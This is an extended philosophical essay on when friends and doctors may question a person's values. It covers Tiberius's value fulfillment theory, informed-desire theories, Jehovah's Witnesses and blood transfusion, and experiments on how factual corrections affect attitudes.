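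Their main argument for the deliberative model is that autonomy requires people to assess their own values critically, which people often do by talking with someone else. They add that people expect a good doctor to make recommendations and argue for them, and that patients already choose doctors partly for the doctors' values. Like Mill, they distinguish persuading from imposing, so they deny that the model is disguised paternalism. They think that if doctors lack the training or time for such conversations, medical schools should provide the training and insurers should pay for the time.

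The argument from autonomy supports the deliberative model less than Emanuel and Emanuel suggest. A doctor can help a patient assess her values by asking good questions, without telling her which values are worthier. The example of the smoker also doesn't show that doctors need to supply new values, because most smokers already care about their health and a doctor can appeal to that value.

Emanuel and Emanuel acknowledge the objections that doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, and that a patient's care should not depend on the values of whichever doctor she happens to see. They also accept that other models suit some situations better. One example is a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who has decided against further chemotherapy if she relapses. She relapses a few months before her first grandchild is due, and is torn between refusing treatment and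 trying to live long enough to see the child. They think her doctor may justifiably take the interpretive approach, since her values are clear but conflict.

### Brutal friends

Emanuel and Emanuel compare the deliberative doctor to a friend, and Mumford (2022) defends this kind of friend in *Find Brutal Friends*, an essay in the magazine Comment. He opposes the popular idea that a true friend helps people reach whatever goals they already have. His models include Mr Knightley in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who tells Emma it was unfeeling to mock the impoverished Miss Bates, and Socrates, who turns down Alcibiades as a lover and makes him admit that his political career is a waste of time. Mumford thinks people discover values rather than create them. In his view, two friends are therefore answerable to the same good, so one can question the other's goals without claiming to be superior.

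Mumford's main argument is against subjectivists, among whom he includes Tiberius. He imagines Danny, a 22-year-old whose chief value is getting wrecked on drink and drugs. Mumford asks on what grounds a friend could suggest rehab if the friend's job is to help Danny fulfil his values. A subjectivist might say that Danny would want rehab if he knew more. Mumford replies that this just reintroduces the helper's supposedly superior wisdom. He compares the subjectivist to someone who tells an unhappily married friend that, deep down, they want to honour their vows. If the married friend no longer recognises any such desire, the adviser is really recommending fidelity because it is good.

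Mumford is right to be suspicious of helpers who attribute deep desires to people whenever it suits their own opinions. But Danny is a poor example of someone whose values a helper could criticise only by an objective standard. In Mumford's description, Danny denies that he is an addict and thinks drink and drugs are the best way to get the peak experiences he craves. A helper who questioned only facts and means could dispute both beliefs.

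Mr Knightley's rebuke also differs from questioning a value for someone's own good, because he is mainly defending Miss Bates. He would have had reason to speak even if the insult had done Emma no harm. Mumford gives a better example, a father who is hardly ever at home. His wife tells him that he is neglecting the children and missing something that would be good for him. The second complaint is about his own good, and it seems perfectly reasonable.

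Mumford then imagines that she chains the father to the kitchen wall, so that he sees his children all the time. The father still does not get what he was missing, because engaging with his children is good for him only if he does it willingly. So Mumford, like Savulescu, allows a helper to challenge a person but not to force a better life on him. Mumford also admits that when he fails to confront his own friends, he tells himself he is afraid of interfering, but he is usually more afraid that they will reject him. A helper who thinks another person's ends are none of his business may want to check whether he has the same motive.

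### The grass-counter and the person who has adapted to servitude

Danny has several false beliefs, but some people seem to have poor values without being wrong about any facts. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. A helper who doesn't judge ends has nothing to correct in him, while one who does can say that he is wasting his gifts. Savulescu describes a composite theory on which well-being consists in worthwhile activities that a person both wants and enjoys. By that standard the man's life lacks something, because he wants to count grass and enjoys it but achieves nothing worthwhile.

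It is less clear that anyone should tell him so. Rawls supposed that the man could enjoy nothing else and that there was no feasible way to change him, and concluded that counting grass was good for him. A helper who talked such a man out of it would leave him with no pleasure, so even an objectivist has little reason to try. In real life, a friend could not be sure that nothing else would please him. Rawls also considered whether such a man might be counting grass to avoid other people. A friend who suspected this could ask him about it, or invite him to dinner, without arguing that grass is not worth counting.

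In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Tiberius suggests that objectivists and subjectivists about well-being take up different perspectives, which serve different practical interests. This may explain why people are torn about the grass-counter. Parents deciding how to raise a child have good reason to hope for more than a life spent contentedly counting grass, and they can act on that hope, while a friend who meets the grass-counter at fifty has to begin with what he is like now.

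A person who has adapted to servitude is a harder case for those who would leave ends alone. Suppose a woman has belonged to a household since childhood, takes pride in obeying her master and wants no other life. She may be as content as the grass-counter, but her contentment results from an injustice. Symons and Pennings (2022), in *Respect for autonomy in medical ethics*, discuss what the philosopher Serene Khader calls inappropriately adaptive preferences, harmful preferences that people develop in response to unjust conditions. Charlotte Lucas in *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, comes to want to marry the loathsome Mr Collins because single women in her society have little chance of financial security. Symons and Pennings also mention a patient who keeps asking for cosmetic treatment because she has absorbed the idea that older women are ugly, and patients who refuse life-prolonging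 treatment because of prejudices against disabled people.

A helper who keeps to facts could still do something for the woman in the household. People adapt to the options they think they have, so he could tell her that the law allows her to leave and that someone would employ her. But she might know this and still believe that she exists to obey. He would then have to stop, which seems wrong, because anyone who cared about her would want to tell her that her life matters as much as her master's. This is a strong case for allowing helpers to question whether a value is worth holding.

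This reasoning is difficult to extend to less extreme cases. Symons and Pennings conclude that there is no straightforward way to distinguish inappropriately adaptive preferences from normal ones. Adapting to one's circumstances is often sensible, as when a climber with a ruined knee takes up chess. Even when the circumstances are unjust, questioning the preference may not help. Charlotte, for example, would gain little from hearing her friend criticise Mr Collins unless the friend could also offer her an income.

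Helpers may also share the prejudices that other people have adapted to. A doctor who thinks life with a disability is hardly worth living will see nothing to question when a patient refuses treatment for that reason, and may instead question a patient who accepts treatment. So a helper should have some evidence besides his own dislike of what someone values before telling her that she values it only because she has been treated unjustly.

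## The view that a value may be questioned only by the person's own standards

Valerie Tiberius defends *internal criticism*, a way of questioning a person's ends that appeals only to that person's other values, feelings and beliefs. On her view, Jane's friend may doubt whether writing novels is good for Jane, but his reasons have to come from what Jane cares about and what she is like. He can point out that the novels bring her little of the accomplishment she wants, but he can't object to them merely because he thinks writing bad novels is a poor way to spend forty years.

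### A life rich in fulfilled values

Tiberius set out the theory behind this view in 2014, as a middle position between theories that accept people's desires as they are and theories that disregard them. Some earlier philosophers had also sought a middle position, arguing that what is good for someone is what she would want if she were rational and knew all the facts. Tiberius thinks they were on the right track, but critics have called their ideal of full information alienating or even incoherent. Her theory replaces desires with values, and the ideally informed person with an ideal kind of life.

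In the 2014 version of value fulfillment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils values that suit her emotions, that she can realise together, and that she sees as making her life go well. To fulfil a value, she must succeed by its standards and still think that those standards matter. A person can therefore fail without knowing it. For example, a man who values being a good listener may not notice that he often interrupts people. A person also does not fulfil a value by succeeding at something she has stopped caring about.

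The best life for someone is one with as much value fulfilment as she can get, given her personality and environment. Tiberius does not think anyone can work this out by adding up small gains and losses. Some values matter more than others, and many depend on one another, so getting more of one at the expense of the rest may be no improvement. Tiberius also thinks each person has a set of roughly equally good lives open to her, and that the set changes as she makes choices. A young person who wants meaningful work might do equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but the comparison is different for someone who has practised law for twenty years. So it is not enough for Jane's friend to imagine a good life for her as a potter. Her life as a novelist might be about as good, and if she is sixty, the potter's life may no longer be available.

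### How the theory gives a helper grounds for doubt

On this theory, a value is open to doubt when it interferes with a life rich in fulfilled values. In Tiberius's example of a person with anorexia, the value of thinness conflicts with physical and mental health, and eventually with staying alive, which the person must do to fulfil any value at all. The review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a person whose obsession with money or fame interferes with her other values, and another who does not value her health, although she needs it to achieve the things she does value. A helper can therefore criticise a person's failure to value something as well as the values she already holds.

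A value can also be unsuitable in itself. Tiberius calls a value *appropriate* if it suits a person's emotions and desires, and if that person endorses it on reflection and can fulfil it along with their other values. In her interview with the University of Minnesota Alumni Association, she adds that people must be able to fulfil such values in their actual circumstances. Jane's writing fails this requirement in the original example. She may love writing and endorse it wholeheartedly, but she will never succeed at it by her own standards.

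To find out whether a value is doing this kind of damage, a helper has to identify the person's core values, judge how well she is meeting them, and estimate how likely she is to become highly fulfilled if she keeps living as she does. Jane's friend might conclude that she wants to create things and accomplish something, that she creates a great deal but accomplishes little, and that the next ten years will probably be much the same. He then has to consider which changes would help, which of them she could make, and what she thinks is good for her.

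Jane's friend could be wrong about any of this. Tiberius recommends that helpers learn more about the person and about human psychology, and that they begin with values almost everyone shares, such as health, friendship and security. She thinks this helps more than one might expect, because a great many people would benefit from something as simple as relief from pain or poverty. But it doesn't help Jane's friend much. He can safely assume that she wants to accomplish something, but not that selling a few pots would feel like an accomplishment to her.

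### Why a poor value is not enough reason to act

Tiberius argues that even a helper who is right about all this should usually respect the values a person already has. She judges the harms of intervening by their effect on value fulfilment too. People value their friendships and their peace of mind, and a friend who acts against their other values may damage both. It is rarely wise, for example, to take drastic measures to stop a friend from pursuing a bad romance. When a professional ignores a client's values, the client may feel disrespected and trust such professionals less in future, and the professional may violate the obligations of the job.

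Success at an unsuitable value also has rewards. A salesman who would be happier as a gardener may still enjoy winning the regional prize and earning his colleagues' respect. If a friend talks him out of sales, he will lose these things immediately and may wait years for gardening to replace them. In Tiberius's version of the example, such rewards give Jane's friend little reason not to question her writing, because it brings her only frustration. In real life, Jane might belong to a writers' group that she loves, and her friend would have to take that into account before concluding that she would be better off without the novels.

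Tiberius may overstate how bad it is to damage a friendship. In *Friendships Need to Go Wrong in Order to Go Right*, Niker and Specker Sullivan (2025) argue that close friends can benefit from well-meant mistakes if they repair the damage afterwards. In their example, from the television series *Insecure*, Issa's boyfriend Nathan ignores her for a month and then turns up with flowers on her birthday. Her best friend Molly sends him away and doesn't tell Issa until the end of the day. Issa is furious, and the two friends part on bad terms, although they later reconnect. Niker and Specker Sullivan think that repairing such a rupture can help friends understand each other better, and that friendships with some reparable ruptures are often better than friendships with none. They add that a friend can also cause conflict by waiting too long to help, out of misplaced deference.

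If they are right, a helper should not treat every quarrel as a pure loss, or assume that saying nothing is safe. But he can't know beforehand whether the friendship will recover, and they accept that some ruptures are good reasons to end a friendship. They distinguish innocent ruptures, which reveal nothing wrong with the relationship, from ruptures that show it is already deteriorating. Molly's mistake led to the second kind, because she and Issa had been growing apart. Molly also overrode what Issa wanted. If she had told Issa that Nathan was at the door and asked whether she really wanted to see him, Issa might have been annoyed, but she would have had much less to forgive. Their argument therefore supports a friend who wants to ask a difficult question more than one who wants to take over. It offers little support to doctors, because it concerns intimate relationships between equals.

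### The four conditions of 2014

Although poor values do not usually justify acting against them, Tiberius thinks that they sometimes do. She holds that it can make sense for a helper to discount, ignore or override a person's actual values under four conditions:

1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has a suitable relationship with the person, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in communicating and how far their lives are intertwined.
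4. The helper is well placed to know about the harm, the prospects of change and the relationship.

The condition about harm separates values that put a person in clear danger from values that are only somewhat less than ideal. Tiberius's examples are someone addicted to drugs and someone who has been in a cult long enough to value belonging to it. Helping them may require ignoring or overriding what they currently value, because their health or even their lives may be at risk. The condition about change rules out efforts that would upset the person without doing any good.

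These conditions do not directly settle when a helper may ask a question. The University of Oxford's abstract of Tiberius's 2013 talk, *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*, likewise says that her subject is when one may discount, ignore or override a friend's own conception of the good. Giving advice might do this too, but it is the mildest of the actions she lists in the 2014 paper, and if the conditions tighten for more intrusive actions, they should loosen for milder ones. Asking Jane whether she still gets what she wants from writing is milder than advising her to stop. It need not discount her value, because she may say yes and her friend may believe her.

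Tiberius's own examples suggest that she would accept much weaker conditions for mild actions. She thinks a student who asks a teacher for guidance might benefit from advice to change her goals. This advice could make sense even if the goals were merely unpromising rather than harmful, and the teacher takes little risk in giving it because the student has asked.

The condition about knowledge has to be especially weak for questioning, because a helper often learns what he needs to know by asking. If Jane's friend had to be sure that writing was bad for her before he could ask how it was going, he would have to decide without her answer, which is the best evidence available. He needs only enough evidence to make the question worth her time, and he should be ready to drop the matter if her answer shows he was wrong.

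### Applying the conditions to Jane

Jane's writing harms her somewhat. Years of frustration are bad for her, and on Tiberius's theory this is because she wants to accomplish something and does not. The harm is certainly enough to justify asking her about the writing, but it is too slight to justify cancelling her place at a writers' retreat, because the frustration does not endanger her as a cult or an addiction might.

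Even if Jane will never give up her dream of being a writer, she might be able to change what she counts as success. She could write for the pleasure of her grandchildren and stop treating each publisher's rejection as proof that she has accomplished nothing. Her friend could suggest this without knowing that she will accept it, although he has little reason to suggest it again if she has already rejected it three times.

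Whether the relationship condition is met depends on who is asking. A friend of thirty years who has read every draft is better placed to question Jane than a brother-in-law who has always thought novelists should get proper jobs. Jane might reasonably suspect him of caring more about being right than about her frustration.

Her friend's knowledge is the weakest point. He has only an opinion about her talent, and it is even harder for him to judge whether another art would suit her better, because she may never have tried one. He does not know enough to tell her to give up writing, but he can say that she has seemed miserable since the last rejection and ask whether she has thought about doing something else.

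If she replies that she was miserable for a week but would not give up her mornings at the desk for anything, his case is much weaker. He can still ask about the accomplishment she used to talk about. If she now says that finishing a book is enough of an accomplishment, whatever anyone thinks of it, he has hardly any internal criticism left to offer. Someone who believed that achievement is good for people whether or not they value it could keep arguing, but on Tiberius's view her friend should probably stop questioning her and go back to reading her drafts.

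### What the 2018 book changes

Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* keeps the main idea of the 2014 paper and develops the theory and the advice to helpers. The test for a value in the book is whether the person endorses it on reflection, rather than whether she sees it as making her life go well. This change makes it easier to question values that she has never thought about. The book also states that criticism must be internal to the person's system of values, which was mostly implicit in the paper.

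The book discusses two challenges for the helper. The informational challenge is to know enough about a friend and about what would make her life go well, and the interpersonal challenge is to deal with her mistakes about this. The book also discusses conflicts between the friend's well-being and the helper's own. According to the Notre Dame review, these difficulties arise for any theory of well-being. This seems right, since someone who believes in objective goods also has to understand his friend and speak to her tactfully. Much of Tiberius's practical advice would therefore still be good if her theory were false.

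The book especially emphasizes humility. Matthews (2019), in *Values as Stars to Steer By*, quotes the book's warning about "egocentric bias", the tendency to assume that other people feel about their situations as we would. People trying to understand a friend often imagine themselves in the friend's circumstances, when they should imagine being the friend. A man who would be crushed by forty rejection letters may assume that Jane is crushed, when she keeps them in a drawer and hardly thinks about them. A humble friend questions such assumptions before questioning her values and, on Tiberius's view as Matthews describes it, often does best just to listen.

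Matthews also reports that Tiberius thinks good friends, once they have listened, can point out conflicts among a person's values, suggest better ways of pursuing those values, and use their own point of view to help her imagine a more fulfilling life within her reach. A friend can do all of this by asking and suggesting. In her own summary of the book in *Books & Papers*, Tiberius recommends attending to how people's values fit together, what they count as success, and how things could change for them over time. Compared with the 2014 conditions, this advice is more about understanding a person's values than about when to act against them.

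### Whether internal criticism brings in outside standards

The claim that criticism stays internal is hardest to defend in an example from the 2014 paper. A woman puts herself and her children at risk by staying with an abusive partner. Tiberius says that valuing this relationship conflicts with other things she values more, "or should value more" if she is to live a life of high value fulfilment. If she already cares more about her children's safety than about her partner, a friend who points this out is appealing to her own values. But if she doesn't, it is less clear whose standard the friend is using to say that she should.

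Mumford thinks the standard really belongs to the helper. He quotes Tiberius's claim, in the 2018 book, that systems of values provide standards of improvement that let a helper look beyond the person's "limited current perspective". He complains that such a helper relies on supposedly superior wisdom. He takes this complaint from the philosopher Robert Adams, who directs it at anyone who tells people what they would want if they knew better.

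The best reply is that Tiberius's "should" is conditional. It refers to what the woman needs to care about to fulfil more of her values over the years. A coach who tells a runner that she should care more about sleep knows more about sleep than she does, but he isn't setting her a new goal. Similarly, a friend may see more clearly than the woman does that she can't keep her job, her health or her other friendships if the abuse continues. She can check what he tells her against her own experience. Adams's complaint has more force against a helper who merely tells her what she would want if she knew everything, since neither of them can check that.

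This reply works as long as the woman wants more of her values fulfilled over time. But suppose she says that she understands the danger and would rather have five years with this man than fifty without him. She knows how to get what she wants, but she rejects the idea that her life should go well by the standard of everything she cares about, added up over the long term. Tiberius's theory still implies that her life will probably go worse if she stays, so it relies on a standard that she does not accept.

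According to the University of Kansas, Raibley and Tiberius claim that unconflicted valuing is directly good for people. This claim raises the same difficulty. A poet who believes her torments improve her work might not want her motives, feelings and judgments to agree, but on their view a helper could still tell her that the conflict makes her life worse in one respect. The Notre Dame reviewer raises a related doubt about a depressed person who values nothing, since it is unclear by which of their own standards their life is going badly.

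Tiberius can accept that her theory contains some standards of this kind. In a 2007 paper, *Substance and procedure in theories of prudential value*, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, she argues that a complete theory of what is good for a person needs both subjective and objective elements. Procedural theories give conditions that anything must meet to be good for someone, while substantive theories specify which things are good. The demand that a person's values suit her and fit together over time looks procedural, because it restricts how her values relate to her and to each other without requiring her to value particular things, such as knowledge, art or marriage. A later theory by Tiberius and the psychologist Colin DeYoung fits this description, because it has no list of things that are good for everyone and allows each person her own list.

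Outside knowledge can also help show whether a value suits someone without telling her what to value. Fabian (2022) argues in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* that psychological theories of the self can explain how people identify, refine and affirm appropriate values. A helper who knew this research might have better grounds than a hunch for thinking that a career built on status would not suit his friend. He would still need to find out whether the general findings applied to her, since she might thrive on status.

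A procedural standard can still be too demanding. According to the Notre Dame review, Tiberius holds that nothing is good for a person unless that person can see it as such. This seems to protect people from standards they could never recognise, but the strength of the protection depends on how much a person may change and still count as someone who "can" see the good. Jane might see the attraction of pottery after one afternoon at a wheel. The woman with the abusive partner might see the good of leaving only after several years away from him, when she had become a rather different person. The more a helper has to imagine someone changing before she would agree with him, the more he relies on his own idea of who she ought to become.

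This danger is much greater when he overrides her values than when he questions them. If he removes her from the house by force, he has to trust his prediction that she will one day be glad of it. If he asks what she thinks the children have learned from watching their father, she can answer by her own standards, and he may learn what they are. Tiberius applies an even stricter rule to governments. In a 2015 paper with Daniel Haybron, she argues that policies to promote well-being must not assume any theory of it and should promote what the people affected see as good for them. So she does not think a standard may be imposed on people just because it correctly describes their well-being.

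Tiberius's view is harder to accept in the case of the woman who takes pride in obeying her master. A helper can ask whether her obedience has kept her from friendships she wanted, or whether she has ever resented an order. She may answer that she has all the friends she wants and has never resented anything. The theory allows criticism of her values, but according to the Notre Dame review, Tiberius concedes that under certain conditions such a life could go well. A helper could then still object to the injustice, but he could not tell the woman that obedience was bad for her without using a standard other than her own.

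## Whether a false belief behind a value is enough to doubt it

A helper who may criticise people only by their own standards has few grounds to criticise a woman who is content to obey. His task looks much easier when someone is simply wrong about a fact. For example, Jane thinks publishers reject her novels because serious fiction does not sell, but an editor has told her friend that the prose is poor. If the friend tells her this, he seems to correct a fact without questioning her values or needing a view about what makes a life good.

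Whether the correction really leaves her values alone depends on how the belief is connected to them.

### Three ways a belief can stand behind a value

Some beliefs are about means, as when a man runs because he thinks it will lower his blood pressure. Others are reasons for valuing something in itself, as when someone treasures a friend because he thinks the friend is loyal. Still others are rationalizations, which people adopt after they already have the value. For example, a man who loves his sports car may convince himself that it was a sound investment.

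Jane's belief that she has talent could play any of these roles. Suppose she has none and her friend convinces her of that.

Suppose that Jane wants recognition, and took up writing novels because she thought she was good enough to win it that way. Her friend's news ruins that plan, but she still wants recognition and so has a reason to try something else. She may grieve for the lost years, but she will probably agree that novels were a poor way to pursue it. A helper can hardly have better grounds for doubting her choice to write novels, but they aren't grounds for doubting her wish for recognition.

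Now suppose Jane thinks she has a gift, and that gifted people should use their gifts even if nobody reads the results. Writing seems worthwhile to her because of this gift, so if she stops believing in it, she may see no point in writing at all. She has no other goal that pottery might serve equally well. Her friend has damaged the value as much as if he had argued against it directly, though he thought he was correcting a fact. Stevens and Casey's advice to ask before offering a momentous argument seems to apply here, even though he is only repeating what an editor said.

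Finally, Jane may write because she loves writing. She started saying she was talented when her sister asked why she had no proper job, and after a few years she believed it. Learning that she isn't talented will hurt her, but she will go on writing and perhaps explain that it keeps her sane. Her belief in her talent was never her reason for writing, so her mistake gives her friend no reason to doubt that writing is good for her, even if he thinks she is being stubborn.

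A friend who does not know which of these is true can ask Jane whether she would keep writing if she knew the books would never be any good. Her answer will help, although people are often unsure why they value things, and thinking about the reasons can change how they feel. Her history is useful too. If she has given four different reasons for writing over thirty years and never written any less, the current one is probably a rationalization.

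A value can also stop depending on the false belief that led to it. Two students might become friends because each wrongly thinks the other comes from the same town. Twenty years later, they value the friendship for other reasons, so the mistake is no reason to doubt it. The man whose friend is swindling him does have reason to doubt his friendship, because he still values it largely for a loyalty that doesn't exist. So a helper needs to know whether the value still depends on the false belief, not just that it began with one.

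### What a person would want if she knew everything

Some philosophers have turned this thought into a general test, by which a person's desires are sound if they would survive the correction of all her mistakes. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on all the relevant available information. He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy, and it must work through the facts alone, without rewards, evaluative language or the influence of anyone's prestige. Jane's love of writing might pass this test even if she started writing because of a mistake.

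In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the ill one, rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. The actual Lonnie might need a doctor's advice, for example, which someone who knew everything would not.

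These theories suit a helper who does not want to impose his own values, because he seems to add only information. But critics doubt that full information settles what a person would want. David Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt that people can represent the same facts vividly in many ways, and that how they represent them affects what they want. Jane might react one way to a table of publishers' acceptance rates and another way to a film of herself at eighty, surrounded by unpublished manuscripts. Both could be accurate, and neither is the only correct way to picture her prospects.

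According to David Sobel (1994), a person would apparently need to experience different lives from the inside to compare them properly. But some lives depend on ignorance, such as that of an Amish person who has no idea what the rest of society offers. Nobody can experience that life as it is while remembering all the others. A person could forget each life before trying the next and recover the memories at the end, but it is unclear that she could then judge them all fairly from a single point of view. Sobel also worries that a fully informed self might see the actual person's limited life the way most people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and wish that person dead.

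Connie Rosati (1995) asks why the informed person's wishes should have any authority, since learning so much would change someone's personality as well as her opinions. If Jane had lived through a thousand possible careers, she might be ironic and detached, and care little about what moves her now. The actual Jane could reasonably ask why she should take advice from a version of herself who no longer shares her concerns. Railton's distinction between what the informed self wants for herself and what she wants for the actual person helps somewhat, but the informed Jane would still be advising her from an outlook that the actual Jane might find repellent.

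Lonnie's case avoids most of these problems because he needs only one fact. He can understand it without becoming someone else, and he already wants to feel better. Jane's case is similar when a friend tells her what an editor said, at least if she writes for recognition. But telling her that she would give up writing if she really understood her life goes well beyond passing on a fact, and neither of them can check whether it is true.

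### Jehovah's Witnesses and blood

A helper and the person he wants to help may not even agree about what would count as correcting a religious belief. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the biblical command to abstain from blood applies to transfusions, and some have refused transfusions that could have saved their lives. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that doctors should help such patients to think more rationally as well as inform them. They think information is valuable because it helps people to reach true beliefs, and people who reason badly may not reach them however much information they get.

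On this view, the choice need not be rational, but the beliefs behind it should be. The patient with gangrene who would rather die with ten toes than live with nine could meet this standard if he understood what gangrene does. He would fail it if he refused surgery because he thought raw vegetables would cure him.

Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, reports that Savulescu and Momeyer accuse the Witnesses of inconsistency and of ignoring evidence. One supposed inconsistency is that Christians drink the blood of Jesus at communion, but Bock replies that Witnesses regard the wine as only a symbol. Savulescu and Momeyer also point out that St Paul told believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law. Bock answers that Paul was criticising those who wanted converts to be circumcised, and that Paul himself delivered the message to abstain from blood. These replies seem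 successful, and they show how easily an outsider who misunderstands a religion can think it contradicts itself.

Bock is less convincing about evidence. He doubts that anything but evidence from God or the afterlife could persuade a Jehovah's Witness to reject the teaching against blood transfusions, which sounds more like a concession than a defence. But he also argues that people may reasonably hold some beliefs firmly and defer to authorities they have reason to trust. Most patients, religious or not, have never tested their beliefs against the best opposing arguments, so a rule that required this would disqualify nearly everyone.

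He mainly objects to making rationality a condition of valid consent. Competent patients often make irrational decisions, and doctors who judged the rationality of patients' beliefs would probably apply the standards of the dominant culture. He cites Kate McMahon-Parkes, who argues that doctors are not qualified to assess religious beliefs. He also cites Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, who want doctors to assess patients' beliefs but count a belief as irrational only if the evidence against it is overwhelming and obvious to almost everyone of similar knowledge and intelligence. They never count religious beliefs as irrational, because many people share them.

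These are good reasons to honour a Witness's refusal, but much weaker reasons to say nothing about it. Bock himself thinks that people with intellectual virtues would welcome chances to test their beliefs, and that a religion that punished its members for discussing doubts with outsiders would not be rational. A doctor can ask a patient how she understands the passage in Acts and still respect her answer.

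A doctor needs to know which belief a patient's refusal of treatment depends on. Ridley, defending the Witnesses' position in *Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood*, writes that they refuse transfusions out of obedience to scripture. If a Witness also mentions the risk of infection, and her doctor shows her that the risk is tiny, she will probably still refuse. The risk was an additional reason, or perhaps only a reason she gave because the doctor seemed unlikely to accept a religious one.

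In September 2026 the religion's Governing Body changed its position to let each member decide, according to conscience, whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person (official announcement, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*). The refusal of whole blood is unchanged. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes this as a move from a central ban on the main components towards individual autonomy, and warns against treating it as the end of the teaching on blood.

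The change makes one kind of correction much easier. A year earlier, a doctor who told a Witness that her faith allowed red cells would have contradicted its official teaching. Now, if a patient refuses red cells only because she thinks her religion forbids them, the doctor can show her the announcement. She may still refuse as a matter of conscience. If she accepts, she keeps her devotion to God and her belief that blood is sacred but changes her view of what they require, which is a change in how she specifies a core value.

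Sometimes a helper thinks a belief is false but has no such announcement to show. Tiberius describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. She would be inclined to talk him into joining another church, but wonders what would happen if he could not stop believing that living as a gay man would lead to eternal damnation. He might then leave his church and spend his life terrified. Tiberius does not rule out trying to change that belief. Her example suggests that a helper who cannot change it should consider what Joe's life would be like if he kept it, not only what would be best for him if he lost it.

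### Experiments on correcting facts

So far Jane's friend has always convinced her, and the difficulty has been what this means for her values. Psychologists and political scientists have tested what happens to people's evaluations when they learn they were wrong. Most of these experiments concern politics, where it is easy to find many people who are mistaken about the same fact.

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. In one study described by Good Authority, a political science site, the average guess was 28% of the population when the true figure was 12%. People who guess high also tend to be more hostile to immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years that tested whether learning the true figure would soften people's views. The information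 lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes.

A 2016 version of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues describes the early experiments, which randomly assigned people to guess the number of immigrants, to guess and then hear the Census Bureau's figure, to hear the figure without guessing, or to do neither. Everyone then rated how much legal immigration they wanted, from 1 (a large increase) to 5 (a large decrease). In 2006, people who guessed and then heard the figure averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make them more restrictive. In 2008, the figure seemed to have the opposite effect: people who heard it averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for people who guessed.

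Hopkins and colleagues ran two larger experiments in 2010, with 957 and 906 respondents, to find out why. When they combined the results, people who heard the figure were 0.10 points more restrictive than people who guessed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For comparison, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by about 0.58 points in one of these surveys. The correction's effect was no clearer among people whose guesses were furthest from the truth.

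Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may exaggerate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the reverse. The exaggeration would then be like Jane's belief in her talent when she writes for love. Or people may care more about what immigrants do than about how many there are, in which case the experiments corrected a fact that few people had relied on. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) reports that most other studies of this kind have also found muted effects, with one exception.

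Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found a similar gap between people's factual beliefs and their evaluations during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In one experiment, some people read a news article about Donald Trump's claims of rising crime, while others read the same article with FBI statistics showing a long decline. Some versions with the statistics also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing them. A second experiment, on the night of a presidential debate, corrected a claim about lost jobs in Michigan and Ohio. In both experiments the corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, and the chairman's dismissal did not prevent this. But the corrections had no measurable effect on what people thought of Trump.

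These supporters accepted that crime had fallen and still preferred their candidate, presumably because they had other reasons for supporting him. Someone who supports a politician for his judges or his tax policy can learn that he was wrong about Ohio and still not have much reason to change sides. Coppock et al. (2023) similarly summarise earlier research as showing that fact-checks reliably improve factual beliefs but have minuscule effects at best on attitudes to the politician. Carey et al. (2024) point out that few studies have examined whether correcting a specific claim changes people's more general beliefs and attitudes, so the evidence is still fairly limited.

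Jane's situation also differs from that of a survey respondent, who reads a paragraph from a stranger and loses nothing by staying wrong about unemployment in Michigan. Jane has decades of work at stake and a friend who can come back to the subject. These differences might make her take the correction more seriously or resist it more.

### When values shape beliefs

A helper who plans to correct a belief and expects the value to change as a result assumes that people base their values on the facts as they see them. In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021) tested whether people's values also influence their factual beliefs. In January 2020, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analysis, they ran an online experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Participants judged how likely six factual statements were to be true, including that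 animals feel less pain than humans. One group first said how far they agreed with six related moral statements, such as that it is wrong to eat animals. A comparison group judged the factual statements without rating the moral ones first.

Thinking about values first had no clear effect on the overall distribution of beliefs, but it widened the gap between left and right. In the comparison group, people on the left and right differed by 0.27 points on a five-point scale of belief. The gap was 0.20 points larger among people who had just considered the moral statements, even though they had received no new information about animals or the other topics. Barron and colleagues found similar results when they compared Democrats with Republicans, and Clinton voters with Trump voters.

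Money did not have the same effect. Participants also divided $3 between themselves and each of several charities, and some knew about this choice before they stated their beliefs. They could have justified keeping the money by deciding that animals feel little pain, but they did not. Barron and colleagues think this may be because people care more about their identity than about such small sums.

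The experiment changed how much people were thinking about their values, not the values themselves, and the shift may partly reflect a wish to agree with one's own political side. It does not show that people generally believe whatever suits their values, but it gives a helper some reason to expect that a belief may be hard to correct because of the value he hopes to change. Jane may believe in her talent partly because she is devoted to writing. If her friend shows her that editors and readers dislike her prose, she may explain this away by deciding that the editors have poor taste or that she is ahead of her time.

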